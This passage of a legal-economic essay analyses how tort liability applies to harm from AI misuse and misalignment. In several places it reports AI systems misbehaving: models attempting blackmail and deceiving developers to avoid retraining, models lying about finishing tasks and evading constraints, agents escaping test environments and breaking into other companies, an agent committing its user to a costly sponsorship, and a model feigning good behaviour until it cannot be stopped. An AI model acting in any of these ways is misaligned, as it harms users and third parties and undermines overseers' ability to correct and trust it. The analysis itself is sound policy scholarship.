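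Courts can judge whether a company did enough isolation, testing and monitoring, because a company can do more of each and an expert can say how much is normal. They cannot fault a company for failing to use an alignment method that nobody has. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that even after a developer takes every known precaution, its model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm. The expected loss is $20 million a year. A research program costing $5 million a year might find a method that halves the risk, which would save $10 million a year. Under negligence, the saving would go entirely to the potential victims, because a company that has taken every reasonable precaution owes them nothing. Strict liability would make the company pay for the harm, so it would keep the saving and have a reason to fund the research. A plaintiff in a negligence case could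 argue that reasonable care includes doing the research, but she would have to prove that it would have succeeded before she was hurt.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability, concludes that negligence law cannot cover harm of this kind at all. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to use. English judges reasoned similarly in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951) that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot avoid substantial danger to passers-by. Ramakrishnan also observes that developers have not tried the defense that worries Weil, that they could not have made the model safe. In the suit over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, OpenAI answered that it had tested its model thoroughly.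 A company that said it had released a dangerous model because it could not make it safe would risk punitive damages.

In the same example, the expected harm is $20 million. If releasing the model is worth $15 million a year to the company and the public together, release is careless. If it is worth $500 million, release is reasonable and the victims bear the loss. Ramakrishnan's answer therefore helps the victims of a reckless release, but not the victims of a valuable model with a risk that nobody can remove. Developers will say that all their models are of the second kind.

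The plaintiff may also struggle to find out what the company did. To help her, Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine. It adapts *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), under which a jury may infer carelessness from an accident that does not ordinarily happen without it, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. If a model does something that would be a crime if a person did it, or violates a clear expectation of safety, the jury could find the developer careless without further evidence. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

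Misaligned behavior, however, may be quite unlike a falling barrel. If even careful developers can't reliably prevent it, its occurrence is weaker evidence that a particular developer was careless. Ramakrishnan thinks a sufficiently egregious malfunction still supports an inference of negligence, because the company either missed a serious risk it should have detected or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. That argument is persuasive when a chatbot urges a teenager to kill himself, but less so for a strange failure that appears once in a hundred million conversations.

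### Proving cause without opening the black box

A plaintiff who proves that a company failed to take reasonable care must also prove that the failure caused the harm. If a company skipped a round of tests and its model later wiped a hospital's servers, the hospital would have to show that the tests would probably have revealed the danger, and that the company would then have fixed the model or held it back. Nobody can establish this by tracing the model's behavior through its billions of numerical weights.

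Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone will have to study a model's internal workings. Courts decide cases about careless truck drivers by looking at accident records, training and supervision, without studying the drivers' brains. A court could similarly look at a developer's test results and release decisions.

Judges also tend to relax the proof of causation when carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a Navy hospital told her to take too much of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is wrong because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a court may infer that the act caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain did not go back to look for a sailor whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. The court awarded full damages, although a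 search might well have failed. A hospital with strong evidence of skipped tests could expect similar leniency on causation.

The evidence may be better than in most accidents, because an agent's instructions and actions can be logged, while a driver's decision to look away from the road leaves no such record. *Acting with AI* proposes that courts treat this log as the main record of where the agent departed from its task. An expert could also rerun the model with and without the missing safeguard, though its behavior may vary between runs.

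Finding the expert could be the harder part. Ramakrishnan notes that many of the people who understand these systems work for the developers or used to, and he suspects that many former employees still hold shares. The independent groups that test models depend on the developers for access. All of them have a reason not to testify against the developers, which is another argument for his malfunction doctrine.

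### Was it foreseeable?

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that an AI system's autonomy can shield the people behind it from liability, because its autonomy obscures the foreseeability and intent that liability usually depends on. In their example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user asked for nothing illegal, and the developer did not know about the request.

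A developer would have trouble making this argument about hacking or deception today, because a plaintiff usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan collects several warnings that a plaintiff could show to a jury:

- In staged experiments, models have attempted blackmail and have deceived their developers to avoid retraining.
- AI companies told the evaluation group METR that their models had evaded constraints and lied about finishing tasks, according to a report it published in May 2026.
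- California and New York now require large developers to plan for a model that commits serious crimes without meaningful human involvement. California's definition mentions cyberattacks, extortion and theft.
- OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face.

Some researchers dispute the experiments, and Ramakrishnan cites a critique of their methods. The dispute matters less for foreseeability than it might seem, because a company that published a warning about its own model can hardly claim it never considered the possibility, even if the experiment behind the warning was artificial. The statutes are even stronger evidence of foreseeability, because they required the company to consider that possibility.

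A general warning supports only general precautions. If a company knows that models under test sometimes attack the barriers around them, it is careless to rely on one barrier. But a company that knows only that models can be misaligned has little idea what to do about it, other than not release them. *Acting with AI* accepts that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class and that this helps to establish a duty of care, but says it does not settle how to divide fault among several parties. A small business that bought an agent to answer its email has probably read none of the warnings, and the jury may have to decide how much it should have known compared with the company that wrote them.

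### A feasible safer design

If a company sold the model, the victim can also claim defective design. In states that require a reasonable alternative design, she faces the same problem as in negligence. The obvious alternative is an aligned model, and she can't identify that design if nobody knows how to make it. The *Restatement (Third)* leaves open the possibility of finding a product defective without a safer alternative, but only if the product is extremely dangerous and has very little social value, so a general-purpose model would hardly qualify.

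California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Under its standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, a plaintiff has to show that the design was a substantial factor in her injury. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and the feasibility of a safer design is only one of the things jurors weigh. Ramakrishnan worries that even this instruction will confuse jurors. Training finds a model's weights by automated trial and error, so no engineer chose the flaw. If the real complaint is that the company tested too little, asking jurors about alternative designs is an awkward way to address it.

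A sensible plaintiff will therefore target the software around the model. *Acting with AI* describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid almost 4,000 euros to attend. In another incident, a coding agent reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. A designer could prevent both kinds of incident without solving alignment, by making the agent ask before it spends money or publishes anything. Under the article's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard, agents would be expected to check the limits of their task, confirm important steps with the user and keep logs.

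A confirmation step is cheap and feasible to build, so a product without one could well be defective. The step works best when an agent misunderstands its task, because an agent that actively gets around its controls might get around this one too.

The consumer-expectations test is also more useful here than in misuse cases, because the user did not want what the model did. An ordinary buyer doesn't expect an assistant to commit him to a five-figure payment. The test is less helpful to a company whose server the assistant attacked, because that company never bought the assistant and may have had no expectations about it.

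### Abnormally dangerous activities

Under strict liability, the plaintiff would not have to identify a precaution that the developer failed to take. The *Restatement (Third)* applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, meaning those that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that are not in common usage. The first condition fits misalignment well if developers are right that some dangerous behavior will survive every known precaution.

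In misalignment cases, the maker may also still have the dangerous object, which removes the usual obstacle to liability. A company that runs an experimental model on its own computers is itself the user, much like a company that stores explosives in its own warehouse.

Ramakrishnan objects to this route on other grounds. He argues that dangerous capabilities will spread, and that once many companies have them, judges will find it hard to call developing such models uncommon. He also finds the boundary unclear. If a model that can attack a power grid unaided is abnormally dangerous, he asks, what about one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code? He thinks a court could draw the line only by weighing risks against benefits, which courts already do more openly under negligence law.

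Ramakrishnan's main objection, as in misuse cases, is that strict liability does not account for benefits the developer does not capture. Weil and the economist Steven Shavell answer that governments should subsidize those benefits and leave strict liability in place. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from disabling a useful feature that might lead to a lawsuit, and that no legislature could tailor subsidies to each feature.

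This objection is strongest for medical advice or coding help, where the same answer cures one user and harms another. It is much weaker for misalignment, since nobody benefits when a model steals. Ramakrishnan concedes that the objection would largely not apply to a narrow rule of strict liability for egregious malfunctions. He still hesitates because a developer may be judgment-proof. Under strict liability, a developer with less than $1 trillion has no reason to prefer a $1 trillion disaster to a $5 trillion one. Under a negligence rule, it at least has some chance of avoiding liability by being careful.

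A court that accepted the argument for strict liability would probably apply it first to experiments with the most powerful models, which only a handful of companies conduct. Even then, the rule would cover only physical harm, so victims of data theft would need another claim.

### Employers and agents

An employer must pay for torts that its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. Several scholars would apply this rule, called vicarious liability, to AI. If a model did something that would be a tort if a person did it, the company behind the model would pay. Mukherjee and Chang point out that Roman masters were liable for business conducted by their slaves, who also had no legal standing. The extent of that liability depended on what the master had authorized.

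Vicarious liability is attractive because it could cover fraud and other intentional wrongs, for which negligence often provides no remedy. Ramakrishnan, who opposes the approach, accepts this advantage. He thinks a court could treat a model as having acted intentionally if the model pursued some end, without first deciding whether it is conscious.

The scope of employment is a bigger problem. *Acting with AI* uses the term "autonomous drift" for an agent that changes its own subgoals without checking with the user, and compares it to an employee's "frolic and detour", a departure from the job for the employee's own purposes. An employer is generally not liable for a frolic. The models in the July break-ins were pursuing their assigned tasks, by means that nobody wanted, so a court could find that they were acting within the scope of employment. A model with aims entirely its own would be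 on a frolic, and its developer would, oddly, escape vicarious liability in the case that people fear most.

A court would also have to decide whether the employer is the user who set the task, the business that offered the agent, or the developer. If the developer published the model's weights and a stranger is running a copy, the developer looks less like an employer than like a school whose former pupil has committed a crime, since it trained the model but does not direct its work.

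Courts would also have to decide what counts as carelessness by a machine. Ramakrishnan imagines a chatbot that tells a user a poisonous mushroom is edible. A court might find the chatbot negligent if it invented the answer. But if it copied the answer from a bad database that its developer supplied, the chatbot arguably behaved reasonably, and the developer would then escape vicarious liability even though the error was the developer's own. Courts could compare the model's error rate with a human professional's, but that stops helping once most doctors use the same diagnostic model, because the court would then be judging the model against its own performance.

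Other parts of agency law, which decide when one person's dealings bind another, could determine whether the man in the Davos story owed the sponsorship money. An agent's promise can bind its principal if the principal gave the other side good reason to think that the agent had authority, and a business that uses software to negotiate should perhaps expect to honor the results. However, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent. These rules also bear more on the user's liability than on the developer's, because the developer was not a party to the deal.

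Mukherjee and Chang want the benefits of the analogy without treating the model as a person. They would keep people and companies as the only defendants and use the system's observable features as evidence about them. Its pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. The safety architecture is good evidence, since the developer chose it. I am less sure about using the model's goals as evidence of intent. If a model pursues a goal its developer tried to train out of it, the pursuit is very weak evidence of what the developer wanted.

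### Animals

The law of animals is a closer analogy in some ways. An animal can cause harm that its keeper did not want, and the victim sues the keeper because she can't sue the animal. The keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the harm its dangerous nature causes. Under the common-law rule, the keeper of a dog is strictly liable only if he knew or had reason to know that this dog was unusually dangerous. Many states have replaced that rule with dog-bite statutes.

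If the most powerful models are like tigers, their developer is liable without proof of carelessness from the first injury, but if they are like dogs, this strict liability begins only after some sign of danger. The dog rule is appealing for a technology that is mostly useful, because it spares the developer of a harmless model from strict liability until tests or incidents reveal a dangerous tendency. It also avoids the scope-of-employment problem, since an owner's liability for a dog bite doesn't depend on whether the dog was acting on the owner's business.

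But unlike a dog, which is one animal with one history, a model can run as thousands of copies, and its developer may replace it every few months. A judge would have to decide whether one version's misbehavior puts the company on notice about the next version, or puts a competitor on notice about a similar model. The rule also applies only to someone who keeps the animal, so it fits a model that the developer hosts but not one that anybody can download. Finally, it penalizes a company for what it learns, because a developer that found a dangerous tendency would become strictly liable for it, while one that had never looked could argue that it had no reason to know.

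### California's AB 316

A developer might try to avoid liability by blaming the model. Air Canada tried a similar defense after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay the passenger $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which analyzes a bill to ban this defense, describes the case and says there were no examples of a defendant using the defense successfully.

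Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence from asserting that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added the section. The governor signed the bill on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the privacy group EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

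Business groups had feared that the bill would keep out all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended it in September 2025 to clarify its effect on other defenses and evidence (California Legislature, 2025). The enacted text lets a defendant raise any other affirmative defense, including with evidence about causation or foreseeability, and offer evidence about the fault of any other person or entity.

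The plaintiff therefore still has to prove everything she had to prove before. A developer can't argue that it isn't responsible because the model did it. It can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did, or that the user caused the harm by switching off a safeguard. These arguments will often rest on the same facts, so judges will have to separate the forbidden one from the permitted ones. The ban will likely also prevent a defendant from asking the jury to assign, say, 40 percent of the fault to the model, since a model is presumably neither a person nor an entity.

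The statute also does not create strict liability. A developer that took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the harm would still win a negligence case.

### The incentive not to look

The dog rule's penalty for knowledge is an extreme form of a problem Ramakrishnan finds throughout tort law. A company's test records may help it show that it was careful, but a plaintiff can also use them to prove causation and seek punitive damages. A company that considers only its own interests may therefore test less or avoid recording what it finds.

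Fear of lawsuits also discourages companies in other industries from researching the risks of their products, and makers of toxic chemicals are the usual example. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI for two reasons. Regulators require makers of many dangerous products to test them and report problems, which offsets the fear of lawsuits, but AI developers face much weaker requirements. The public also depends unusually heavily on AI developers, because they have most of the expertise and all of the unreleased models. The risk that a misaligned model might escape human control is among the least understood, so discouraging research on it would do the most harm.

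Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would solve only part of this problem. A plaintiff would no longer need to prove what the company knew, but punitive damages would still depend on knowledge. Evidence that the model caused the harm would also become more valuable to plaintiffs, because they would need to prove almost nothing else. He gives the example of a company deciding whether to publish its model's weights. If the company hosts the model, its logs may contain evidence that the model was involved in an attack, but victims may never be able to prove this if strangers run copies. Both strict liability and negligence therefore give the company some reason to publish the weights, the riskier choice, but under negligence it also has to worry that a jury will find that choice careless.

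The most direct reply is that failing to test can itself be negligent. A jury would think poorly of a developer that avoided looking for dangers its competitors routinely check for. This argument works for standard tests, but no industry custom requires a company to investigate a risk that only its own researchers suspect. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would help more, at least in its stronger version. Under that version, when a model did something egregious, its developer would have to prove that it had been careful, and a developer with no test records would have nothing to show the jury.

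Lawsuits also reveal information. Plaintiffs in the Raine case allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week, and Ramakrishnan himself cites evidence that private suits have helped to trigger car recalls. But lawsuits can't produce results from tests that nobody ran, and they reveal information only after someone has been hurt.

There is some evidence that companies disclose risks anyway. Anthropic told two of the three organizations about break-ins they had not noticed, which made them potential plaintiffs. But it did so within a week or so of OpenAI's disclosure, when silence might have looked worse, and the damage seems to have been small. A company that discovered a much more expensive failure that nobody else knew about would find it harder to decide whether to disclose it.

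Ramakrishnan proposes regulation in which government or neutral experts make sure that developers investigate risks. California's 2025 law on frontier AI goes part of the way. According to EPIC, it requires the largest developers to publish safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report risks. Legislators dropped several testing requirements from an earlier version, so the law does more to make companies report incidents than to make them look for risks.

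## Economic models of why the largest harms are not deterred

A plaintiff who wins her case still has to collect the damages. Economists have modeled how a company behaves when it knows it could not pay for the worst harm it might cause. These models help explain why liability can work well for a $2 billion accident but badly for a $1 trillion one.

### A limit on what a company can lose

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) set out the standard model. A company spends x on care, and spending more lowers p(x), the probability of an accident that would do harm H. Society is best off when the company minimizes x + p(x)H, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, a company that can always pay will do this, because it bears both costs. But a company with assets A cannot lose more than A, so its expected liability is p(x) × min(A, H), and it takes too little care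 once H is well above A. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 the same as one that would make him liable for $30,000.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that an AI developer has $100 billion, it is strictly liable, and victims always sue and win. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that somebody will misuse its model and do $2 billion of harm. The expected harm and the expected liability are both $20 million a year, so the developer has the right incentive to prevent the misuse. There is also a 0.2 percent chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the developer's expected liability is only $200 million, because it can lose no more than $100 billion.

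A precaution costing $300 million a year would halve the risk of the catastrophe. It would save the public $1 billion a year but the developer only $100 million, so the developer won't take it. The developer would need assets of $300 billion for the precaution to pay for itself.

The limit does even more to weaken the incentive for precautions that make a disaster smaller. An emergency shutdown system that reduced the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion would save the public an average of $1.6 billion a year, but it would save the developer nothing, because $200 billion would still bankrupt it.

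The developer will also be too willing to release the model. Shavell describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because it ignores losses above that amount. In the AI example, the public bears $1 billion a year of expected harm from the catastrophe even with the $300 million precaution, so releasing the model is worthwhile only if its benefits exceed $1.3 billion. But the developer will release it without the precaution if it expects to earn more than $200 million.

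Shavell found that negligence gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does, because a company that takes enough care is not liable at all under negligence. Suppose the precaution costs $150 million instead of $300 million. It still saves the developer only $100 million under strict liability, so the developer leaves it out, but it saves the whole $200 million under negligence, so the developer takes it. At $300 million, the developer leaves it out under either rule. The advantage of negligence also depends on a court knowing which precaution to demand.

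Shavell treated care as effort, which leaves the company's assets intact. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* instead assumes that care costs money, and finds that strict liability can then produce more care than negligence, which reverses Shavell's ranking. The reason seems to be that money spent on care is no longer there for victims to collect if the company goes bankrupt, so the victims in effect pay for part of the care. The effect matters when bankruptcy is likely. In the example above, the chance of bankruptcy after the precaution is 0.1 percent, so the victims' expected share of the precaution's $300 million cost is about $300,000, and the ranking doesn't change.

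Insurance could restore the missing liability, but Shavell explains why companies have little reason to buy it. At a fair price, $1 trillion of coverage would cost the developer $2 billion a year, nine-tenths of which would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. A company that cares only about its average profit would never buy such a policy. A more cautious company might, but only if its assets were large enough relative to the harm.

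The real limit can be lower than the company's assets suggest. Shareholders generally don't have to pay a company's debts, so a parent company can limit its losses by putting risky work in a subsidiary that owns very little, unless a court "pierces the corporate veil" and holds the parent liable. A government might also rescue a developer it considers too important to lose. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls the effect of expecting a bailout "charity hazard". (He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in the case for insurance.) Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that even the government could not pay for a catastrophe that threatens human survival.

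### Harm that nobody traces

The calculations so far assume that victims always sue and win. If q is the chance that they discover who was responsible and prove it, the developer's expected liability falls to q × p × min(A, H). When q is one in ten, the developer expects to pay $2 million a year for the misuse incident instead of $20 million, and $20 million for the catastrophe instead of $200 million.

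In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan object that scholars have used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment-proof" as synonyms. A disappearing defendant is one who is never caught, while a judgment-proof defendant is one who cannot pay. The difference matters because multiplying awards to make up for victims who never sue works only against a defendant who can pay. A tenfold award for the misuse incident would come to $20 billion, which the developer could pay. A multiplier would not help with the $1 trillion catastrophe, because even the unmultiplied award would take everything the developer has.

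The two problems also make each other worse. The developer has enough assets to fully compensate a victim who wins a suit over a $50 billion harm. But if only one case in ten succeeds, the award would have to be $500 billion to correct for the cases that fail, which is more than the developer has. At those odds, the developer can't pay the full corrected award for any harm above $10 billion.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists diffuse, delayed and hard-to-trace harms among the reasons that companies invest too little in safety. Some contributions to risk are too indirect to support any lawsuit. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its model and training, which helps slower rivals catch up and leads the top companies to hurry and take less care. If one of those top companies then causes a disaster, no court would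 sensibly hold the developer that published the details liable. Weil also notes that victims may be unable to enforce a judgment against a foreign developer with few assets in their country, and that governments are often immune from suit.

A catastrophe might be easier to trace than a theft, since governments would put far more resources into investigating it. This is less certain for a pandemic, because investigators still disagree about how Covid-19 began, and the developer of an open-weight model would have no usage logs to give investigators.

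Even when victims can collect damages, liability may have little effect on safety if the developer passes the cost on. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI system to companies that build products with it. Making the provider liable directly raises safety spending but indirectly lowers it by making sales less profitable. Which effect is larger depends on the nature of the safety costs. In one case, the provider raises its fees, and neither safety spending nor anyone's profit changes.

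### Misuse, misalignment and the size of the harm

Liability can fail to deter large harms from misuse as well as from misalignment, even though a criminal who misuses AI leaves victims and evidence. The table below shows one small and one large harm of each kind for the developer in the earlier example, again assuming strict liability and victims who always sue and win.

| Harm | Kind | Size | Yearly chance | Expected harm | Expected liability |
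|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals commit fraud with the model | Misuse | $2 billion | 1% | $20 million | $20 million |
| An agent wipes a company's servers | Misalignment | $500 million | 2% | $10 million | $10 million |
| A terrorist starts a pandemic with the model's help | Misuse | $1 trillion | 0.2% | $2 billion | $200 million |
| A model escapes control and disables power grids | Misalignment | $1 trillion | 0.2% | $2 billion | $200 million |

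The shortfall depends on the size of the harm, not its kind. Neither the victims of a pandemic nor the victims of an escaped model could collect in full from the developer, but the company whose servers the agent wiped can.

In states where each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, a criminal's involvement reduces what the developer owes, but this matters only for small harms. If the jury puts 90 percent of the fault on the criminal, the developer's expected liability for the fraud falls from $20 million to $2 million. Its 10 percent share of the pandemic's $1 trillion in harm is $100 billion, which is everything it has, so its expected liability for the pandemic is still $200 million.

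Market pressure widens the gap in deterrence between small and large harms. Customers will stop buying an agent that keeps wiping their servers, whatever the courts do. Trout argues that this pressure adds to the deterrence from liability mainly for small risks and for accidents involving the product's own buyers. It does much less to deter catastrophes and harm to strangers, such as the victims of a terrorist attack, who were probably never customers.

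The kind of harm still matters indirectly, because catastrophes may differ in how much warning they give. Terrorists are often incompetent, so somebody would probably try and fail to make a weapon with a model's help before anybody succeeded. Those failures might injure a few people, who could sue and draw attention to the larger danger. Weil calls such an event a warning shot and argues that courts should award punitive damages for it, but he concedes that liability cannot address an uninsurable risk that gives no warning.

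A misaligned model might cause no small harms for anyone to sue over before it caused a large one. If it understood that people would retrain or shut down a model that misbehaved, it could behave well until they could no longer stop it. But models have already broken out of tests and attacked other companies, so at least some misalignment shows up early, though nobody knows whether the most dangerous kind would.

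### Research that helps rivals

Misuse and misalignment also differ in who benefits from preventing them. A developer that screens requests, bans criminals and checks its customers' identities reduces its own liability. But if it discovers how to make models reliably pursue the aims people give them, every other developer can use that discovery.

Economists call such knowledge a public good. Weil explains that safety research is non-rival, because one company's use of an idea leaves no less of it for another, and largely non-excludable, because an idea is hard to use without revealing it. Markets produce too little of such goods. Weil is otherwise very optimistic about liability but thinks it cannot solve this problem.

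Suppose that five developers each face the 0.2 percent risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and that a research program would halve the risk for all of them. The program would save the public about $5 billion a year. Each developer's expected liability would fall by only $100 million a year, so none of them would pay more than that for the research. If every developer could pay for the whole harm, each would save $1 billion a year. A single developer would then fund the research if it cost $300 million a year, but not if it cost $2 billion, which is still less than the public would gain. Unlimited assets would therefore not entirely solve the problem. The developers could share the cost, but each would prefer to let the other four pay.

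Liability makes it easier to cooperate on safety research. Trout observes that without it, the many potential victims would have to organize and pay for the research themselves. If developers are liable, only a few companies have to agree. They also have some reason to agree, since one company's disaster would damage the reputation of all of them.

Safeguards and alignment research differ less than this argument suggests. Safeguards are partly a public good too, because competitors can copy a published method for filtering requests. But they benefit the public less than the company that uses them, because a criminal whom one developer turns away can try another. Some alignment research is profitable for developers to fund, because people want assistants that follow instructions. The argument is strongest for research on dangers that customers never notice, such as a model that behaves well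 only while people are watching it.

### Charging more for ordinary accidents

If a developer can't pay for a catastrophe, a court might make it pay extra for smaller accidents instead. *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024, since published in *The Economic Journal*) analyzes that possibility for semi-autonomous products such as self-driving cars.

In one economic model, both the AI and its human user can make mistakes that injure third parties. The AI also creates a risk of harm so large that holding the AI company fully liable is impractical. The company decides how much autonomy to give the AI and how much to spend on research that makes it safer. Since the company doesn't bear the full cost of the largest harms, it may give the AI too much autonomy.

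Chen and Hua find that making the company pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents caused by the AI can correct this. Doing so may reduce the company's safety research, presumably because that research is worth less to a company whose AI does less of the driving, but it can still make society better off. A well-designed rule can produce the right amount of both research and autonomy when the research is "balanced", meaning that it reduces the AI's risks in general, but no liability rule is fully efficient when the research is "targeted" at the extreme risk specifically.

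A much simpler example than theirs shows why. Suppose that every thousand miles of automated driving causes $10 of expected harm from ordinary crashes and $4 from the extreme risk, and that the company never pays any of the $4. Under ordinary liability, the company pays an average of $10 per thousand miles, which is less than the total expected harm of $14. If it has to pay 1.4 times the harm in every ordinary crash, it pays an average of $14.

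Suppose that balanced research would reduce both risks by a fifth. The public would save $2.80 per thousand miles, and the company would save the same amount, a fifth of the $14 it pays. Its incentive to fund the research would therefore equal the public benefit. Targeted research that halves the extreme risk would save the public $2, but the company would still pay $14 because the number of ordinary crashes would stay the same. Raising the multiplier would only discourage automated driving further.

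Hua (2024), presenting *Product Safety in the Age of AI* at the National University of Singapore, added that the best level of liability differs between the AI and its human users even when they cause identical losses. In the example, a human driver's crash is unrelated to the extreme risk, so there is no reason to add 40 percent to the damages.

How bad this is for AI developers depends on whether the research they need is balanced or targeted. If the methods that stop an agent from wiping a server also stop a more capable model from escaping control, alignment research is balanced, and higher damages for small accidents would encourage it. If preventing loss of control requires separate methods, the research is targeted. The same distinction applies to misuse. Checking customers' identities could deter both fraud and terrorism, but a filter that recognizes questions about dangerous viruses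 would not prevent fraud. For targeted research, Chen and Hua conclude that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better than liability.

### Racing, looking and believing

Competition gives developers another reason to neglect risks they won't pay for. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The leader deploys its system and the follower waits. If π is the chance that the system is safe and D is the cost of a catastrophe, the expected loss is (1 − π)D. Both companies suffer it, whichever of them deployed the system, so it cancels out when the leader decides whether to go first. The leader deploys once the prize is worth at least

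I / (π(1 − 2S))

where I is the cost of deploying and S is the follower's share of the prize. D does not appear, so making the catastrophe a thousand times worse would not delay deployment at all.

A penalty that falls only on the leader doesn't cancel out. But a company can't pay damages after a catastrophe that has killed everyone, so the paper would have the leader post money before deployment and lose it if it deploys without a safety certificate. With a deposit of K, the minimum prize rises to

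(I + (1 − π)K) / (π(1 − 2S))

For example, if deployment costs $10 billion, the chance of safety is 90 percent and the follower would get a quarter of the prize, the leader deploys if the prize is at least about $22 billion. A $100 billion deposit raises that threshold to about $44 billion. The cancellation is a strong assumption, however, because it requires the follower to face the same danger by waiting. A company whose restraint made its rivals more cautious would have a selfish reason to hold back.

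Racing also affects whether companies look for dangers. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) model a company that divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating its harms. They study a regulator's fines, which, like damages, require proof of harm. A company competing for the whole market investigates less than a monopolist would, because investigating reduces its chance of winning. Several competitors may still investigate more in total than one monopolist, especially if winning is largely a matter of luck.

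In the model, the fines and bans that make the regulator act efficiently can also leave a company with no reason to investigate. If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator would allow the product anyway, so proof of harm only brings a fine. If the expected harm is very large, the regulator would ban an uninvestigated product, but proof of harm brings a fine that takes all the profit. This gives some formal support to Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages testing. But the model is mainly about products that nobody can easily modify once the harm is known, such as asbestos. An AI developer that finds a flaw can often retrain its system or add a filter, so it has more to gain from investigating.

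Finally, how well liability deters a developer depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. If the developer in the earlier example thinks the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is 0.01 percent instead of 0.2 percent, it will act as if its expected liability were $10 million instead of $200 million. Trout thinks overconfidence is common in a young industry of venture-backed startups.

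Mandatory testing could help with both limited assets and mistaken beliefs. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing is enough alone. But if testing is cheap, combining it with developer liability comes close to the best outcome, even when developers cannot pay for all the harm.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in a later version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, focus on disagreement about risk. They show that taxes meant to make developers pay for expected harm fall short, because developers' beliefs differ and the regulator can't observe them. They propose that the regulator decide whether a system can go straight to the public or must first run in a sandbox, a restricted setting for experiments, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. In the model, this achieves the best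 outcome for society. In practice, it requires a sandbox that both reveals and contains the danger, and in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to keep models inside their test environments.

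## Proposals for strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance

A court can't collect $1 trillion from an AI developer after a catastrophe, but it could make the developer pay damages earlier for having risked one. Weil (2024) proposes a liability system based on this idea in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Critics have disputed nearly every part of the proposal, and he concedes many of their points.

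### Paying for the catastrophe that didn't happen

Weil treats the danger from AI as an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. Economists often recommend taxing such costs. A carbon tax makes sense because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, and flood victims couldn't trace the flood to one company's emissions. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil told the podcast host Daniel Filan that AI differs on both points. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so a tax on size would not track the danger. A harmful AI system also usually hurts particular people, who can sue the company behind it.

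He would hold developers of dangerous models strictly liable. He prefers this to negligence partly because a negligence case usually examines only how somebody carried out an activity. After a crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether she needed an SUV when a sedan would have been enough.

Others have proposed strict liability alone. Tech Policy Press's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Its main example, a model that helps somebody develop a bioweapon, is a case of misuse. Strict liability for catastrophes does little by itself, because the developer can't pay the damages from a catastrophe.

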